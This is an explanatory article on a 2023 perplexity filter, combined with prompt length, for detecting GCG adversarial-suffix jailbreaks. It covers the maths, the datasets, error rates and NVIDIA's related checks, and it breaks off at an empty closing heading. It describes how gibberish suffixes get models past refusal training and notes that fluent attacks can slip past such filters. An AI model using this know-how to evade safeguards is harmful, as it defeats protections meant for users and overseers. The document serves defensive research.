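# Alon and Kamfonas's perplexity filter for adversarial-suffix jailbreaks

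## Adversarial suffixes and how perplexity is measured

A perplexity filter uses a language model to score how improbable a chatbot prompt is, and flags the prompt if the score is too high. In the summer of 2023, researchers took up the idea as a defense against adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text, usually gibberish, that an attacker adds to the end of a request so that a model trained to refuse it complies. That August, *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) proposed catching such prompts with GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI had announced in 2019. The final version of the paper adds prompt length as a second signal, because improbability alone also flags many ordinary prompts.

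### Refusal training and the suffix

Language models first learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which doesn't teach them to refuse requests, so developers add a later stage of training. In the simplest version, described in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026), developers fine-tune the model on harmful queries paired with refusals. The other common method, according to *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of answers to train the model. Either way, the model learns to answer dangerous requests with something like "I can't help with that". OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* says this older training taught models to either comply fully or refuse, depending on the prompt. With GPT-5, OpenAI switched to judging the safety of the answer instead, but the attacks of 2023 targeted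 models trained the older way.

Refusal training teaches a model a tendency from examples, which is weaker than a rule. Xue and colleagues took harmful queries from a training set and had another model remove the harmful intent while keeping the rest of the wording. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet became a request to open one legally. A version of Llama 3 without refusal training refused 3.6% of these harmless queries. It refused all of them after fine-tuning on refusals alone, and 71% when the training also included benign examples. After this training, innocent wording alone could trigger refusal. This does not explain how a suffix works, but it makes it less surprising that some other wording can prevent refusal.

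Jailbreaks are prompts that get around a model's refusal training. Early ones took human ingenuity to write and broke easily. In July 2023, Andy Zou, Zifan Wang, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson automated the search for them in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which introduced the method now known as Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. GCG looks for a suffix that makes the model as likely as possible to begin its answer by agreeing. It tries replacements for pieces of the suffix, using the model's gradients (calculations of how a change in the input would change the result) to pick promising ones, and keeps those that help.

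The search scores a suffix only on the answer it produces, so it doesn't favor a fluent phrase over a jumble of broken words, brackets and stray punctuation. Jumbles are also far more numerous. With a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's, a sequence of twenty tokens can take about 10^94 forms, hardly any of which are English. Attackers also had little reason to make suffixes readable. Attacks on image classifiers are supposed to change a picture in ways a human won't notice, but *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) points out that nobody checks the prompts that go into a chatbot, so there is little value in hiding an attack in one. A perplexity filter relies on suffixes being unreadable, so it works less well against later attacks that read like ordinary text.

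GCG needs access to a model's internals, but the suffixes it finds can also work on closed models. Zou and colleagues ran their search on two sizes of Vicuna, an open model, and the resulting suffixes also drew objectionable answers from the public versions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Wang decided to try the attack on ChatGPT while the team was discussing its success against Meta's open chatbot, and they were surprised that it worked. So in 2023 a company could not protect itself just by keeping its model private. Alon and Kamfonas already expected that developers had blocked the best-known published suffix, and Xue and colleagues write that many recent models better resist the earlier forms of attack.

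### From token probabilities to one number

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. GPT-2's list has 50,257 entries, according to Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced the model. At each position in a text the model assigns every entry on the list a probability of coming next, given the tokens so far. To score an existing text, one looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and does this all the way along. Perplexity condenses the results into one number:

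PPL(x) = exp[ −(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ]

Here x is the text, t is the number of tokens in it, and p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability of the i-th token given the ones before it. The natural logarithm of a probability below one is negative, so the minus sign makes each token's contribution positive, and less probable tokens contribute more. The formula averages these contributions over all the tokens, then takes the exponential to undo the logarithm.

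As Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *N-gram Language Models*, the probability of a text shrinks as the text gets longer, so a filter that used raw probability would flag every long prompt. Dividing by t gives a per-token figure that can be compared across lengths. Their textbook also shows how to interpret perplexity, using a language of three colour words. If each word is equally likely at every step, the perplexity is 3, the number of possible words. If one colour has a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, a text with four instances of the common colour and one of a rare colour has a perplexity of only 1.89, although three words remain possible. A perplexity of 55 therefore means that the model's uncertainty was, on average, about the same as in a choice among 55 equally likely tokens. A model that assigned equal probability to every token in GPT-2's vocabulary would give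 any text a perplexity of 50,257.

Perplexity for ordinary prose is far below that. The smallest GPT-2 model scored 29.41 on a standard test set of Wikipedia text and 75.20 on another set whose sentences were shuffled. Radford and colleagues reported these results on a scale that may not match per-token perplexity, so the figures give only a rough sense of the range.

A prompt's perplexity depends on the model, how the text is cut into tokens, and the procedure used to calculate it. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, the documentation that Alon and Kamfonas follow for their formula, reports two results for the same GPT-2 model on the same text. The perplexity is 19.44 when the software cuts the text into separate blocks, and 16.44 when the blocks overlap so that the model can use more of the preceding text. A threshold that suits one set-up may therefore be wrong for another.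 The software also gives the first token no score, because nothing precedes it, so a one-token message has no perplexity. Alon and Kamfonas ran into this with 33 different messages in a set of real conversations, including "Yes", "Continue" and "thanks".

GPT-2 assigns gibberish high perplexity because its only training task, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), was "to predict the next word" in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Training raises the probability of the tokens that people wrote next. Since the probabilities at each position must add up to one, this lowers the probability of unlikely continuations. Word order alone makes a large difference. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a language model rates "all of a sudden I notice three guys standing on the sidewalk" as far more probable than the same words jumbled.

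GPT-2's training text sharpens the contrast between ordinary prose and adversarial suffixes. Radford and colleagues had found many unintelligible documents in less filtered scrapes of the web, so they kept only pages that Reddit users had linked to and others had voted up, a little over eight million in all. Alon and Kamfonas credit this human curation for the method's success, saying it gave GPT-2 something close to a human sense of what real text looks like. That is plausible, but GPT-2 learned which text is common on English-language web pages, so a harmless prompt that is uncommon there can also have high perplexity.

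### Why the length of the prompt matters

Perplexity is an average over a prompt's tokens, so it can be low even when the prompt contains a run of improbable tokens. The prompts and figures below are invented to show the arithmetic, on the assumption that the suffix gets the same token probabilities wherever it appears.

| Invented text | Tokens | Average negative log probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
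| Short request | 20 | 4 | about 55 |
| Short request plus suffix | 40 | 6.5 | about 665 |
| Long ordinary text | 200 | 3 | about 20 |
| Long ordinary text plus the same suffix | 220 | 3.55 | about 35 |
| Ten-token stretch inside the suffix | 10 | 9 | about 8,100 |

In the second row, twenty tokens averaging 4 and twenty averaging 9 give an overall average of 6.5, and exp(6.5) is about 665. This is well below 4,080, the approximate midpoint between 55 and 8,100, because the averaging happens on the logarithmic scale. In the fourth row, the suffix makes up only one eleventh of the text, so the average is (200 × 3 + 20 × 9) / 220, or about 3.55.

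A plain perplexity filter flags a prompt when the perplexity of the whole prompt exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 200, the filter passes the short request alone and flags it when the suffix is added, but it misses the suffix behind the long text. Any threshold low enough to catch that long attack would also flag the short request without a suffix, because the attack has the lower perplexity (35, compared with 55).

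A windowed perplexity filter avoids the dilution. Jain and colleagues split the prompt into contiguous chunks, score each one, and flag the prompt if any chunk exceeds the threshold. They use ten-token chunks, so a twenty-token suffix fills at least one chunk completely, wherever the cuts fall. In the example, that chunk scores about 8,100 no matter how much ordinary text surrounds it.

Scoring a prompt in chunks makes the filter more sensitive to isolated oddities. An average over ten tokens varies more than an average over two hundred, so a surname, a formula or a typing error can give a single chunk a very high score, and a long prompt has many chunks where this might happen. A windowed filter therefore needs its own threshold. Jain and colleagues set theirs at the highest score of any chunk in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests without suffixes. They set their plain filter's threshold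 from the whole-prompt scores of the same collection.

With that choice, every harmful request in AdvBench passes both filters if it has no suffix. Perplexity does not measure harm, and a dangerous request in clear English looks like any other clear English. The model must still be trained to refuse such requests. The filter is for cases where an attacker has bypassed that training, and it makes sense only as one layer among several. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, a report on the International AI Safety Report, describes developers combining refusal training in the model with separate filters on inputs and outputs.

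### Counting the mistakes

A false negative is an attack that the filter misses, and a false positive is a benign prompt that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of benign prompts that the filter flags. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are attacks, and recall is the share of attacks that it flags. Lowering the threshold generally raises recall but reduces precision.

Alon and Kamfonas judge their filters by the F2 score, which folds precision and recall into one figure between 0 and 1:

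F2 = 5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP)

TP (true positives) is the number of attacks the filter flags, FN (false negatives) is the number it misses, and FP (false positives) is the number of false alarms. The 2 in the name is the value of a setting usually written β. The documentation for *fbeta_score* in scikit-learn, a widely used software library, describes β = 2 as making recall twice as important as precision. The formula squares β to get the 4, so one missed attack adds as much to the denominator as four false alarms.

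To illustrate the effect, suppose two filters each screen 100 attacks mixed in with 10,000 benign prompts. The first catches 90 attacks and wrongly flags 40 benign prompts, so its recall is 90% and its precision is 69%. The second catches 70 attacks and flags no benign prompts. The second filter scores higher on F1, which weights precision and recall equally (82% to 78%), but the first scores higher on F2 (85% to 74%).

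Alon and Kamfonas chose β = 2 because they cared more about catching real attacks than about sparing every harmless prompt. This makes sense when a missed attack may give someone dangerous instructions and a false alarm only makes a user rephrase. They write that the choice depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake, the mix of prompts the filter will meet, and the other defences in place. For example, there is less reason to favour recall if the chatbot would refuse most of the attacks anyway. Jain and colleagues suggest passing flagged prompts to other defences instead of discarding them, which would make false positives much less disruptive for users.

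F2 also leaves out the benign prompts that the filter correctly lets through, so readers cannot tell from the score alone how often the filter will flag ordinary users' prompts. The score also depends on the ratio of benign prompts to attacks. If the first invented filter receives 20,000 benign prompts instead of 10,000, with the same 100 attacks and the same false-positive rate, it raises 80 false alarms. Its F2 falls from 85% to 79%, although the filter has not changed.

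## The 2023 experiment and what it found

Gabriel Alon and Michael Kamfonas posted the first version of their paper on 27 August 2023, a month after Zou and colleagues introduced GCG, and revised it on 5 and 7 November. In the abstract shown for the second version, they present high perplexity as an effective signal and report that nearly 90% of the prompts with adversarial suffixes scored above 1,000. In the third version they are less optimistic about using perplexity alone, calling false positives a significant challenge, and they add a classifier that also uses the prompt's length. The file had already quadrupled in size with the second version, so they had probably done much of the extra work by then and rewrote the abstract two days later.

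### The attack prompts

Alon and Kamfonas generated their attacks by running the code that Zou and colleagues had released, with Vicuna-7B as the target. The run took 50 hours on one A100 GPU and produced 1,407 prompts, 21 for each of 67 harmful objectives. For each objective, 20 prompts had suffixes produced by the search, and one had the row of exclamation marks that GCG starts with and replaces piece by piece.

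Alon and Kamfonas also tested the filter on 79 jailbreak prompts that people had written by hand. The prompts came from a public collection on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, and were listed there as having got past GPT-4's defenses. They are written in normal prose, so there was little reason to expect GPT-2 to assign them a low probability.

Alon and Kamfonas labelled a prompt as an attack if it was designed to be one, whether or not it jailbroke a model. They tried some of the GCG prompts on Vicuna-7B and show examples that succeeded, but their detection rates cover all attempts, successful or not. This is a reasonable choice for a filter, since stopping an attack that would have failed does no harm. However, the rates don't show how well the filter catches the attacks that work, which matter most. For example, if only 100 of the GCG prompts in a test worked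 and the filter's four misses were all among them, it would have caught 96% of the working attacks, even if it caught 99% of all attempts.

### The benign prompts

Alon and Kamfonas also gathered 174,923 benign prompts from seven public datasets, about 118 for every attack.

| Dataset | What the prompts contain | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tapir | Examples for training models to follow instructions | 116,862 | 66.8% |
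| Open-Platypus | Science, reasoning and question-answering tasks | 24,926 | 14.2% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | A passage and a question about it | 11,873 | 6.8% |
| Instructional code search | Python programming tasks | 10,000 | 5.7% |
| Puffin | People's messages in conversations with GPT-4 | 6,994 | 4.0% |
| BoolQ, from SuperGLUE | A passage and a yes-or-no question | 3,270 | 1.9% |
| DocRED | Passages of several sentences | 998 | 0.6% |

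Alon and Kamfonas made the SQuAD and BoolQ prompts by attaching each passage and question to a fixed instruction they wrote. The programming tasks are the first 10,000 in a much larger dataset and may not be representative of it. For Puffin, they looked at all 6,994 human messages and, separately, at only the 3,000 that opened a conversation. The opening messages resemble GCG attacks more closely, because those also arrive without any earlier conversation, but the total of 174,923 includes all 6,994.

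### How the classifier decides

GPT-2 computed the perplexity of each prompt as a whole. The classifier received only this value and the number of tokens in the prompt.

The classifier uses LightGBM, a software library that builds many small decision trees. Each tree adds or subtracts points based on the answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the perplexity is above 500 or the length is below ten tokens. LightGBM fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, then adds up the points from all the trees. It uses the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) to turn the total, s, into a probability that the prompt is an attack.

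An invented example with two decision trees shows how prompt length helps as a second signal. Suppose the first tree adds 3 points if the perplexity exceeds 500 and subtracts 3 otherwise, while the second subtracts 5 if the prompt has fewer than ten tokens and adds 1 otherwise. A forty-token prompt with a perplexity of 900 gets 4 points, which corresponds to a 98% probability of being an attack. A six-token prompt with the same perplexity gets −2, or 12%. A filter based only on perplexity would treat both prompts the same way. With many trees, the model can assign different probabilities to small ranges of perplexity and length, so it can learn that a certain perplexity is suspicious at one length and normal at another.

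Alon and Kamfonas split the attacks 50:25:25 and the benign prompts 70:15:15 into training, validation and test sets. LightGBM builds its trees from the training set. The validation set lets developers compare model settings on prompts the model has not learned from, and the test set is for the final evaluation. Attacks were scarce, so putting a larger share of them into validation and testing made those results less dependent on luck. It also left fewer attacks for training, roughly 740 alongside 122,000 benign prompts.

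With so few attacks, a model that labeled every prompt benign would be right more than 99% of the time. Accuracy would have been a useless target, and Alon and Kamfonas tuned the classifier for the F2 score instead. Because of the different ratios, attacks also made up a larger share of the test set (about one in 70 prompts) than of the whole collection. Attacks are probably a far smaller share of the prompts a public chatbot receives, so the classifier's F2 would be lower there.

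### What it caught

GPT-2 assigned the GCG prompts very low probability. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, and every prompt that Alon and Kamfonas considered relevant scored above 200. On a plot of perplexity against length, the GCG prompts form two groups. The small group with low perplexity consists of the starting prompts, which contain rows of exclamation marks. An exclamation mark is an unlikely way to continue a sentence, but after several in a row another is easy to predict, which lowers the prompt's perplexity.

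The classifier caught 355 of the 359 GCG prompts in the test, or 98.9%. That count excludes ten prompts whose suffix was only repeated exclamation marks. The exclusion is fair, since the search had not yet changed these prompts and the starting prompts did not succeed as attacks in Alon and Kamfonas's tests. It is a little inconsistent, though, because Alon and Kamfonas otherwise label prompts by intent and count failed attempts as attacks.

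The classifier flagged none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test set. About half of the 79 human-written jailbreaks were in its training data, but these forty or so prompts had ordinary perplexity and were mixed with more than a hundred thousand benign ones, so separating them would have improved LightGBM's fit very little. Any rule loose enough to catch them would probably have flagged many benign prompts of similar length. The sample is small, and a detector that caught 12% of such jailbreaks would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of catching none of 23. Even so, the result is to be expected from a method that measures how unusual the text is, and later tests of human-written jailbreaks are consistent with it.

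In their text, Alon and Kamfonas attribute all the misses to human-written prompts, but their results table also shows four missed GCG prompts. The correct total is therefore 27 misses, 23 of them human-written. The error hardly changes the detection rate, but it obscures a drawback of the second signal. If all the relevant GCG prompts had a perplexity above 200, a plain filter with a threshold of 200 would have caught every one. The classifier missed four of them in exchange for far fewer false alarms.

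The overall F2 score was 94.2%, and 99.1% without the human-written set. Missed attacks account for nearly all of the overall shortfall from 100%. With 355 attacks caught and 27 missed, a classifier with no false alarms would score (5 × 355) / (5 × 355 + 4 × 27), or 94.3%.

This makes the headline F2 score depend heavily on the mix of attacks. Human-written jailbreaks were only 6% of the attacks in the test, because of how many prompts Alon and Kamfonas happened to find and generate. If the test had contained 359 of each kind and the classifier had caught the same share of each, F2 would have been about 55%. The separate results are more informative than either combined score, since they show that the classifier caught nearly all of the adversarial-suffix attacks and none of the human-written ones.

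### Why the detection rate may not carry over

All the GCG prompts came from the released code's default settings, with a single starting length for the suffix. Their lengths therefore varied mainly with the length of the harmful request, and slightly with differences in how Vicuna and GPT-2 split text into tokens. This made length unusually helpful to the LightGBM classifier, which could learn that high perplexity means an attack only within a certain band of lengths. That pattern holds in this data but has nothing to do with how adversarial suffixes work. A prompt with a suffix of another length, or with a longer request, could fall outside the band, and Alon and Kamfonas did not test any such prompts. Perplexity is the more general signal because GCG's search does not favor readable text, while length helps only as long as attackers keep to similar lengths.

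The way Alon and Kamfonas divided the prompts raises another doubt, because they do not say that they kept all the suffixes for one objective in the same part of the data. If they assigned prompts individually at random, the chance that all twenty searched suffixes for a given objective stayed out of the training half is about one in a million. Almost every harmful request in the test would then have appeared in training too, with a different suffix. The suffixes for the same request may also have been similar, since GCG changes a suffix only a little at a time.

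This overlap is less serious than it would be in many machine-learning experiments, where a model could memorize the requests, because this classifier uses only two numbers and can't recognize a request by its wording. The overlap could still help it, since prompts for the same objective have nearly the same length and related suffixes may have similar perplexities. A test prompt could therefore fall close to a training prompt already labelled as an attack. The overlap also makes the result look more precise than it is, because the 359 test prompts come from at most 67 objectives and are not independent trials. Keeping all the prompts for each objective in the same part of the data would have left only about 17 objectives for the final test, but the result would have been a better guide to how the classifier handles a new request.

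Alon and Kamfonas acknowledge that they measured perplexity only with GPT-2. The figures of 200 and 1,000 therefore apply only to GPT-2, and the classifier would need retraining for use with another model. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, a 2024 study, avoids depending on a particular neural model by estimating probabilities from counts of short token sequences in a large body of text.

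They also chose to study an attacker with a modest budget. Many people could afford to rent one A100 for about two days and run published code on it, and a filter that stops them is useful even if a better-funded attacker could get past it. This attacker is easy to catch partly because of the budget, but also because the released code does not account for a perplexity filter. The experiment therefore measures how well the filter works against someone who is not trying to evade it. Readable attacks are harder to catch. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that perplexity filtering worked extremely well on one gibberish attack but poorly on readable ones. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) note in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* that fluent attacks can match the perplexity of normal prompts.

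The benign prompts are less varied than their number suggests, because two thirds of them come from Tapir. MattiaL's *Dataset Card for Tapir-Cleaned* describes a smaller release of that dataset, with 67,697 rules from IFTTT, a service that links apps and household devices so that an event in one triggers an action in another. Each example contains a person's description of a rule and an instruction to rewrite it in a set format, and the instruction is the same throughout the published data, *tapir cleaned 67k*. The descriptions range from muting a phone at bedtime to advertisements for astrologers, with some hashtags and a little Spanish.

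Alon and Kamfonas used a larger release of 116,862 examples and joined the instruction to the description in each. If that release follows the same pattern, most of their benign prompts began with the same sentence of about thirty tokens. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so it would have given those tokens identical probabilities in every prompt, bringing the prompts' perplexities closer together. When the description was only a few words long, the shared sentence would have made up most of the prompt. It would also have kept these prompts from being very short, and perplexity is least stable for very short texts. Puffin, the only one of the seven datasets made up of people's messages to a chatbot, supplied 4% of the benign prompts.

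## Ordinary prompts flagged by mistake

Real chat messages made up a small part of the benign data but included some of the prompts that a perplexity filter handles worst. Alon and Kamfonas found high perplexity among single words and short phrases taken from conversations, especially those with non-English words, mathematics, code, misspellings or odd symbols. Some harmless prompts had ten times the perplexity of the attacks.

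### Why harmless text can outscore an attack

Very short messages score high because their perplexity is averaged over so few tokens. In a two-token message, GPT-2 scores only the second token, so the perplexity is one divided by that token's probability. If that probability is 1 in 8,000, the message scores 8,000. In a GCG prompt, the readable request lowers the average, so a suffix that would score 8,000 by itself might bring the whole prompt to only 600 or 700. A harmless two-word reply can therefore score ten times as high as an attack.

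Hugging Face's *Metric Card for Perplexity* includes a small example of ordinary text with high perplexity. GPT-2 scored three texts, "lorem ipsum", "Happy Birthday!" and "Bienvenue", and their average perplexity was 646.75. "Lorem ipsum" scored only 32.25, so the other two must average 954, and at least one of them would fail a filter with a threshold of 900. "Lorem ipsum" probably scored so low because it appears on many web pages, which makes the second word easy to predict from the first. A short greeting without context can be harder for the model to predict, even though it is meaningful.

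Missing context makes this worse. The messages in Puffin include "389" and "conservative", which presumably made sense in their original conversations, but GPT-2 processed each message alone. One-token messages like these, or "yes", got no score because they have no earlier token to predict from. Hugging Face's perplexity code requires at least two tokens, unless the user has it add a special start marker before the text. A filter can safely let one-token messages through, since one token can't hold both a request and a suffix.

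Code, mathematics and misspellings can also raise the perplexity of longer prompts. A programmer can give a variable almost any name, the digits of a number are hard to guess, and a misspelled word often breaks into pieces that rarely occur together. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* adds web addresses to the list and cautions that one threshold may not suit prompts on every topic.

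A prompt's language can affect the rate of mistaken flags even more. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* tested a filter based on counts of token pairs in a huge, officially English collection of text, with a threshold that let through 99.9% of real text from that collection. Given 300 harmful requests without suffixes, which a gibberish filter should pass, it rejected one in English (0.3%), but 29% when they were translated into German, 37.7% in French and 68.7% in Finnish. The paper describes the rates as relatively low for most languages with simple word forms, but a chatbot that rejected more than a third of requests in French would be of little use to French speakers.

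Oddly, the same filter rejected only 1% of the Russian translations and none of the Chinese or Korean ones. Complicated word forms can't fully explain this, since Russian has many of them. Perhaps the tokenizer cuts unfamiliar scripts into very small pieces, which follow one another more predictably than the fragments of a Finnish word. These percentages are for that filter, not GPT-2, but GPT-2 was also trained mainly on English, so anyone using it on other languages should test each one separately.

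### How much length helps

Many of the benign prompts with huge perplexities were very short, so length separates them from the attacks. A suffix attack has to contain both a request and a suffix, and the suffixes that Alon and Kamfonas generated started out as twenty exclamation marks, so none of their attacks could be as short as "Happy Birthday!".

Alon and Kamfonas compared their classifier with plain perplexity filters. The best single threshold for F2 was 997, which they rounded to 1,000. On the test prompts, the plain filter's F2 was 87.2% at that threshold and 83.3% at a threshold of 400, while the classifier's was 94.2%.

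They do not report how many benign prompts each filter flagged, but it is possible to work this out roughly from the scores, because they give each F2 twice, with and without the 23 human-written jailbreaks. Suppose the plain filters missed all 23, which is likely, since those prompts had perplexities like ordinary text. Then the two versions of the formula are:

Without human-written prompts: F2 = 5TP / (5TP + 4(359 − TP) + FP)

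With them: F2 = 5TP / (5TP + 4(359 − TP) + 92 + FP)

The 92 is four times the 23 extra misses. At a threshold of 1,000, the scores are 91.6% and 87.2%, and solving the two equations gives about 334 attacks caught and 53 false positives. Because the published scores are rounded to a tenth of a percentage point, the number of false positives could be anywhere from roughly 20 to 90. The same calculation for the threshold of 400 uses scores of 87.0% and 83.3%. For the classifier, the numbers of attacks caught and missed are already known, and one is the only number of false positives that fits both of its scores.

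| Filter | F2 | GCG prompts caught, out of 359 | Benign prompts flagged, out of about 26,000 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 351 to 359 (calculated) | 230 to 270 (calculated) | About 1% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 327 to 341 (calculated) | 20 to 90 (calculated) | 0.1% to 0.3% |
| Perplexity and length (LightGBM) | 94.2% | 355 | About 1 (calculated) | About 0.004% |

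The estimates agree with another figure in the paper. Nearly 90% of the 1,407 GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, or about 94% excluding the 67 starting prompts. The calculation estimates that a threshold of 1,000 would catch 93%.

Considering length as well as perplexity helps on this data. Lowering the threshold on perplexity alone from 1,000 to 400 catches perhaps twenty more attacks but adds about two hundred false alarms, while the classifier catches about as many attacks as the lower threshold with almost no false alarms. However, length can't prevent false alarms on long prompts with high perplexity under GPT-2, such as a page of Finnish or a table of measurements. The benign data had little text of that kind, apart from the Python tasks and some of the science questions.

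The plain filters would probably also have a higher false-alarm rate on other data. Two thirds of the benign prompts came from Tapir, and these probably shared an opening instruction and may have raised few false alarms. If they raised none, the rate among the remaining prompts would be three times the overall rate, or about 3% at the threshold of 400.

### A threshold set from harmless-looking text

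Jain and colleagues got much worse results in September 2023, when they ran their filters on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions for testing chatbots. The plain filter, which scores the whole prompt, flagged 6.3% of the prompts on average, and the windowed filter, which scores the prompt in windows, flagged 8.9%. The rates varied widely depending on which of five chat models they used to calculate perplexity. The plain filter's rate ranged from 2.7% with Falcon to 11.1% with Vicuna, and the windowed filter's from 2.5% with ChatGLM to 16.2% with Guanaco. With ChatGLM and MPT, the windowed filter flagged slightly fewer prompts than the plain one, which is possible because each filter had its own threshold.

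Most of the difference between these rates and the ones implied by Alon and Kamfonas's scores probably comes from how each team chose its threshold. A typical GCG prompt has much higher perplexity than a plain English request, which leaves a wide range of possible thresholds between them. Alon and Kamfonas looked for the value that best separated attacks from benign prompts, and it was just below the perplexity of most attacks. Jain and colleagues used the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, without looking at benign prompts or attacks. AdvBench's harmful requests are mostly short, plain sentences, so this threshold fell near the bottom of the range, and the filter flagged any instruction with higher perplexity than those requests, even if it was benign.

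The false-positive rate also depends on the mix of prompts. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions on varied subjects, with no block of near-identical prompts like Tapir to lower the average. The mix can greatly affect even detectors that don't use perplexity. In *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, Galinkin and Sablotny (2024) tested PromptGuard, a text classifier, which wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless entries in one public dataset and 51% in another.

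Setting the threshold at the highest perplexity in a reference set is unreliable, because a single odd prompt can determine it. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, set their threshold the same way but used a different set of harmful requests, JailbreakBench, and a different scoring model, Llama 2. Their filter let through 62% of GCG prompts, whereas Jain and colleagues' plain filter had let through at most 1%. The attacks were not the same, so the threshold may not account for all of the difference. Still, the method is hard to recommend, because it gave one team a filter that was too strict and another a filter that was too lax.

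A developer can instead choose a tolerable rate of false alarms and measure how many attacks the filter then catches. Google's researchers did this for Gemini, setting the threshold to flag 1% of a set of harmless emails, all of them spam. The filter caught 75% of gibberish attacks against one version of the model and 69% against another. This approach at least makes explicit how often harmless text is flagged, although the 1% holds only for text similar to those emails.

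Jain and colleagues rounded the share of ordinary prompts flagged in their own tests up to one in ten and concluded that rejecting so many would be "untenable". They suggest treating a flag as a reason for further checks, such as having another model paraphrase the prompt, which tends to destroy a gibberish suffix but preserve an ordinary question. Paraphrasing every prompt made the chatbots' answers worse, by about 10% for Vicuna and 15% for Guanaco on AlpacaEval, but most users would avoid this loss if only flagged prompts were paraphrased. Jain and colleagues also suggest using flags to help find malicious users, in which case one strange message would presumably count for less than several in a row.

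### Two checks in NVIDIA's toolkit

Perplexity filters are also available in software that companies can install. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's library for adding safety checks to a chatbot, has two, both using a larger version of GPT-2. NVIDIA's reference page for these checks, *Jailbreak Protection*, lists their default thresholds and error rates.

One check computes the perplexity of the beginning and the end of a prompt separately and flags the prompt if either exceeds 1,845.65. This suits suffix attacks because long ordinary text in the middle can't dilute the score. The check applies only to prompts of more than twenty words, so it doesn't flag the short replies that a plain filter can flag by mistake. NVIDIA reports that it catches 49 of 50 GCG prompts and flags 0.04% of benign ones.

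NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest score among those same 50 prompts, which guaranteed that it would catch 49 of them. For new attacks of exactly the same kind, a threshold chosen this way would catch about 96% on average, because the expected share below the second-lowest of 50 random scores is 2/51. That is still very good, but it doesn't measure detection of attacks made with another model or other settings. The false-positive rate is more informative than the detection rate because NVIDIA did not use the benign prompts to choose this threshold. The benign prompts came from three collections that also contain harmful prompts or jailbreaks, plus 1,000 examples from Dolly, a set of instructions.

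The other check divides the prompt's length by its perplexity and flags the prompt if the result is above 89.79. It uses the same two quantities as Alon and Kamfonas's classifier but looks for nearly the opposite. A prompt with a length of 2,000 and a perplexity of 20 scores 100, so the check flags it. A prompt with a length of 200 and a perplexity of 1,000 scores 0.2 and passes. The check therefore lets gibberish through and flags long, fluent prompts, as many human-written jailbreaks are.

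Many benign prompts are also long and fluent. The check catches 31.19% of the jailbreaks in NVIDIA's data and flags 7.44% of the benign prompts. The highest score in the collection, 3,418.62, belongs to a benign prompt. Many of the false positives NVIDIA reviewed resembled system prompts, the standing instructions that developers write for a chatbot. Some were mislabeled, so the true rate may be a little lower. NVIDIA considers the check generally safe for simple question answering. But its sample configuration sets thresholds for both checks, and a developer who runs both should expect a false-positive rate of at least 7.44% on prompts like those in NVIDIA's data, not the other check's 0.04%.

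NVIDIA warns that both checks are meant for English and will flag significantly more benign prompts in other languages or in code. This is expected for the check on beginnings and endings, because unfamiliar text normally has high perplexity. It is more surprising for the other check, because high perplexity lowers the ratio. Long, repetitive code may be the cause, since each line makes the next easier to predict.

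### How many flags are real attacks

Even a false-positive rate of 0.04% can mean that most flags are mistakes, because attacks are rare. Suppose a chatbot receives a million prompts, 100 of them suffix attacks, and the filter has 98% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.04%, as NVIDIA reports for its check on beginnings and endings. The filter would flag 98 attacks and about 400 of the 999,900 benign prompts, so only about one in five flagged prompts would be an attack.

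The 6.3% false-alarm rate that Jain and colleagues measured for their plain filter would produce about 63,000 false alarms per million prompts, and one flag in 640 would be a real attack. The rate implied for Alon and Kamfonas's classifier, one benign prompt in about 26,000, would produce only 38 false alarms per million, so most flags would be correct. However, that rate is based on a single false alarm, and the true rate could easily be several times higher even for the same kinds of prompts.

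The figure of 100 attacks per million is an assumption, and public datasets are a poor guide to the real number. Galinkin and Sablotny report that 226 of the 10,164 entries in ToxicChat, one of the collections NVIDIA used, are labeled as jailbreaks, though they think the true count is slightly lower. That is about 2%, more than 200 times the share in the example. If 2% of a chatbot's prompts were suffix attacks, about 98% of the same filter's flags would be correct. A developer who measured precision on such a mix could find it much lower after launch.

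Low precision matters less if a flag only triggers a second check. NVIDIA's *Use Jailbreak Detection Heuristics*, a tutorial for the same toolkit, presents the perplexity checks as a cheap, fast alternative to asking a language model whether each prompt is safe. In its demonstration, the chatbot refuses the flagged prompt outright. A system can also use the two methods in sequence, as Jain and colleagues propose. In the example of a million prompts, the language model would examine only the 498 flagged ones, and if it judged them well, most of the 400 people with harmless prompts would notice at most a short delay.

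## Attacks that read like ordinary text

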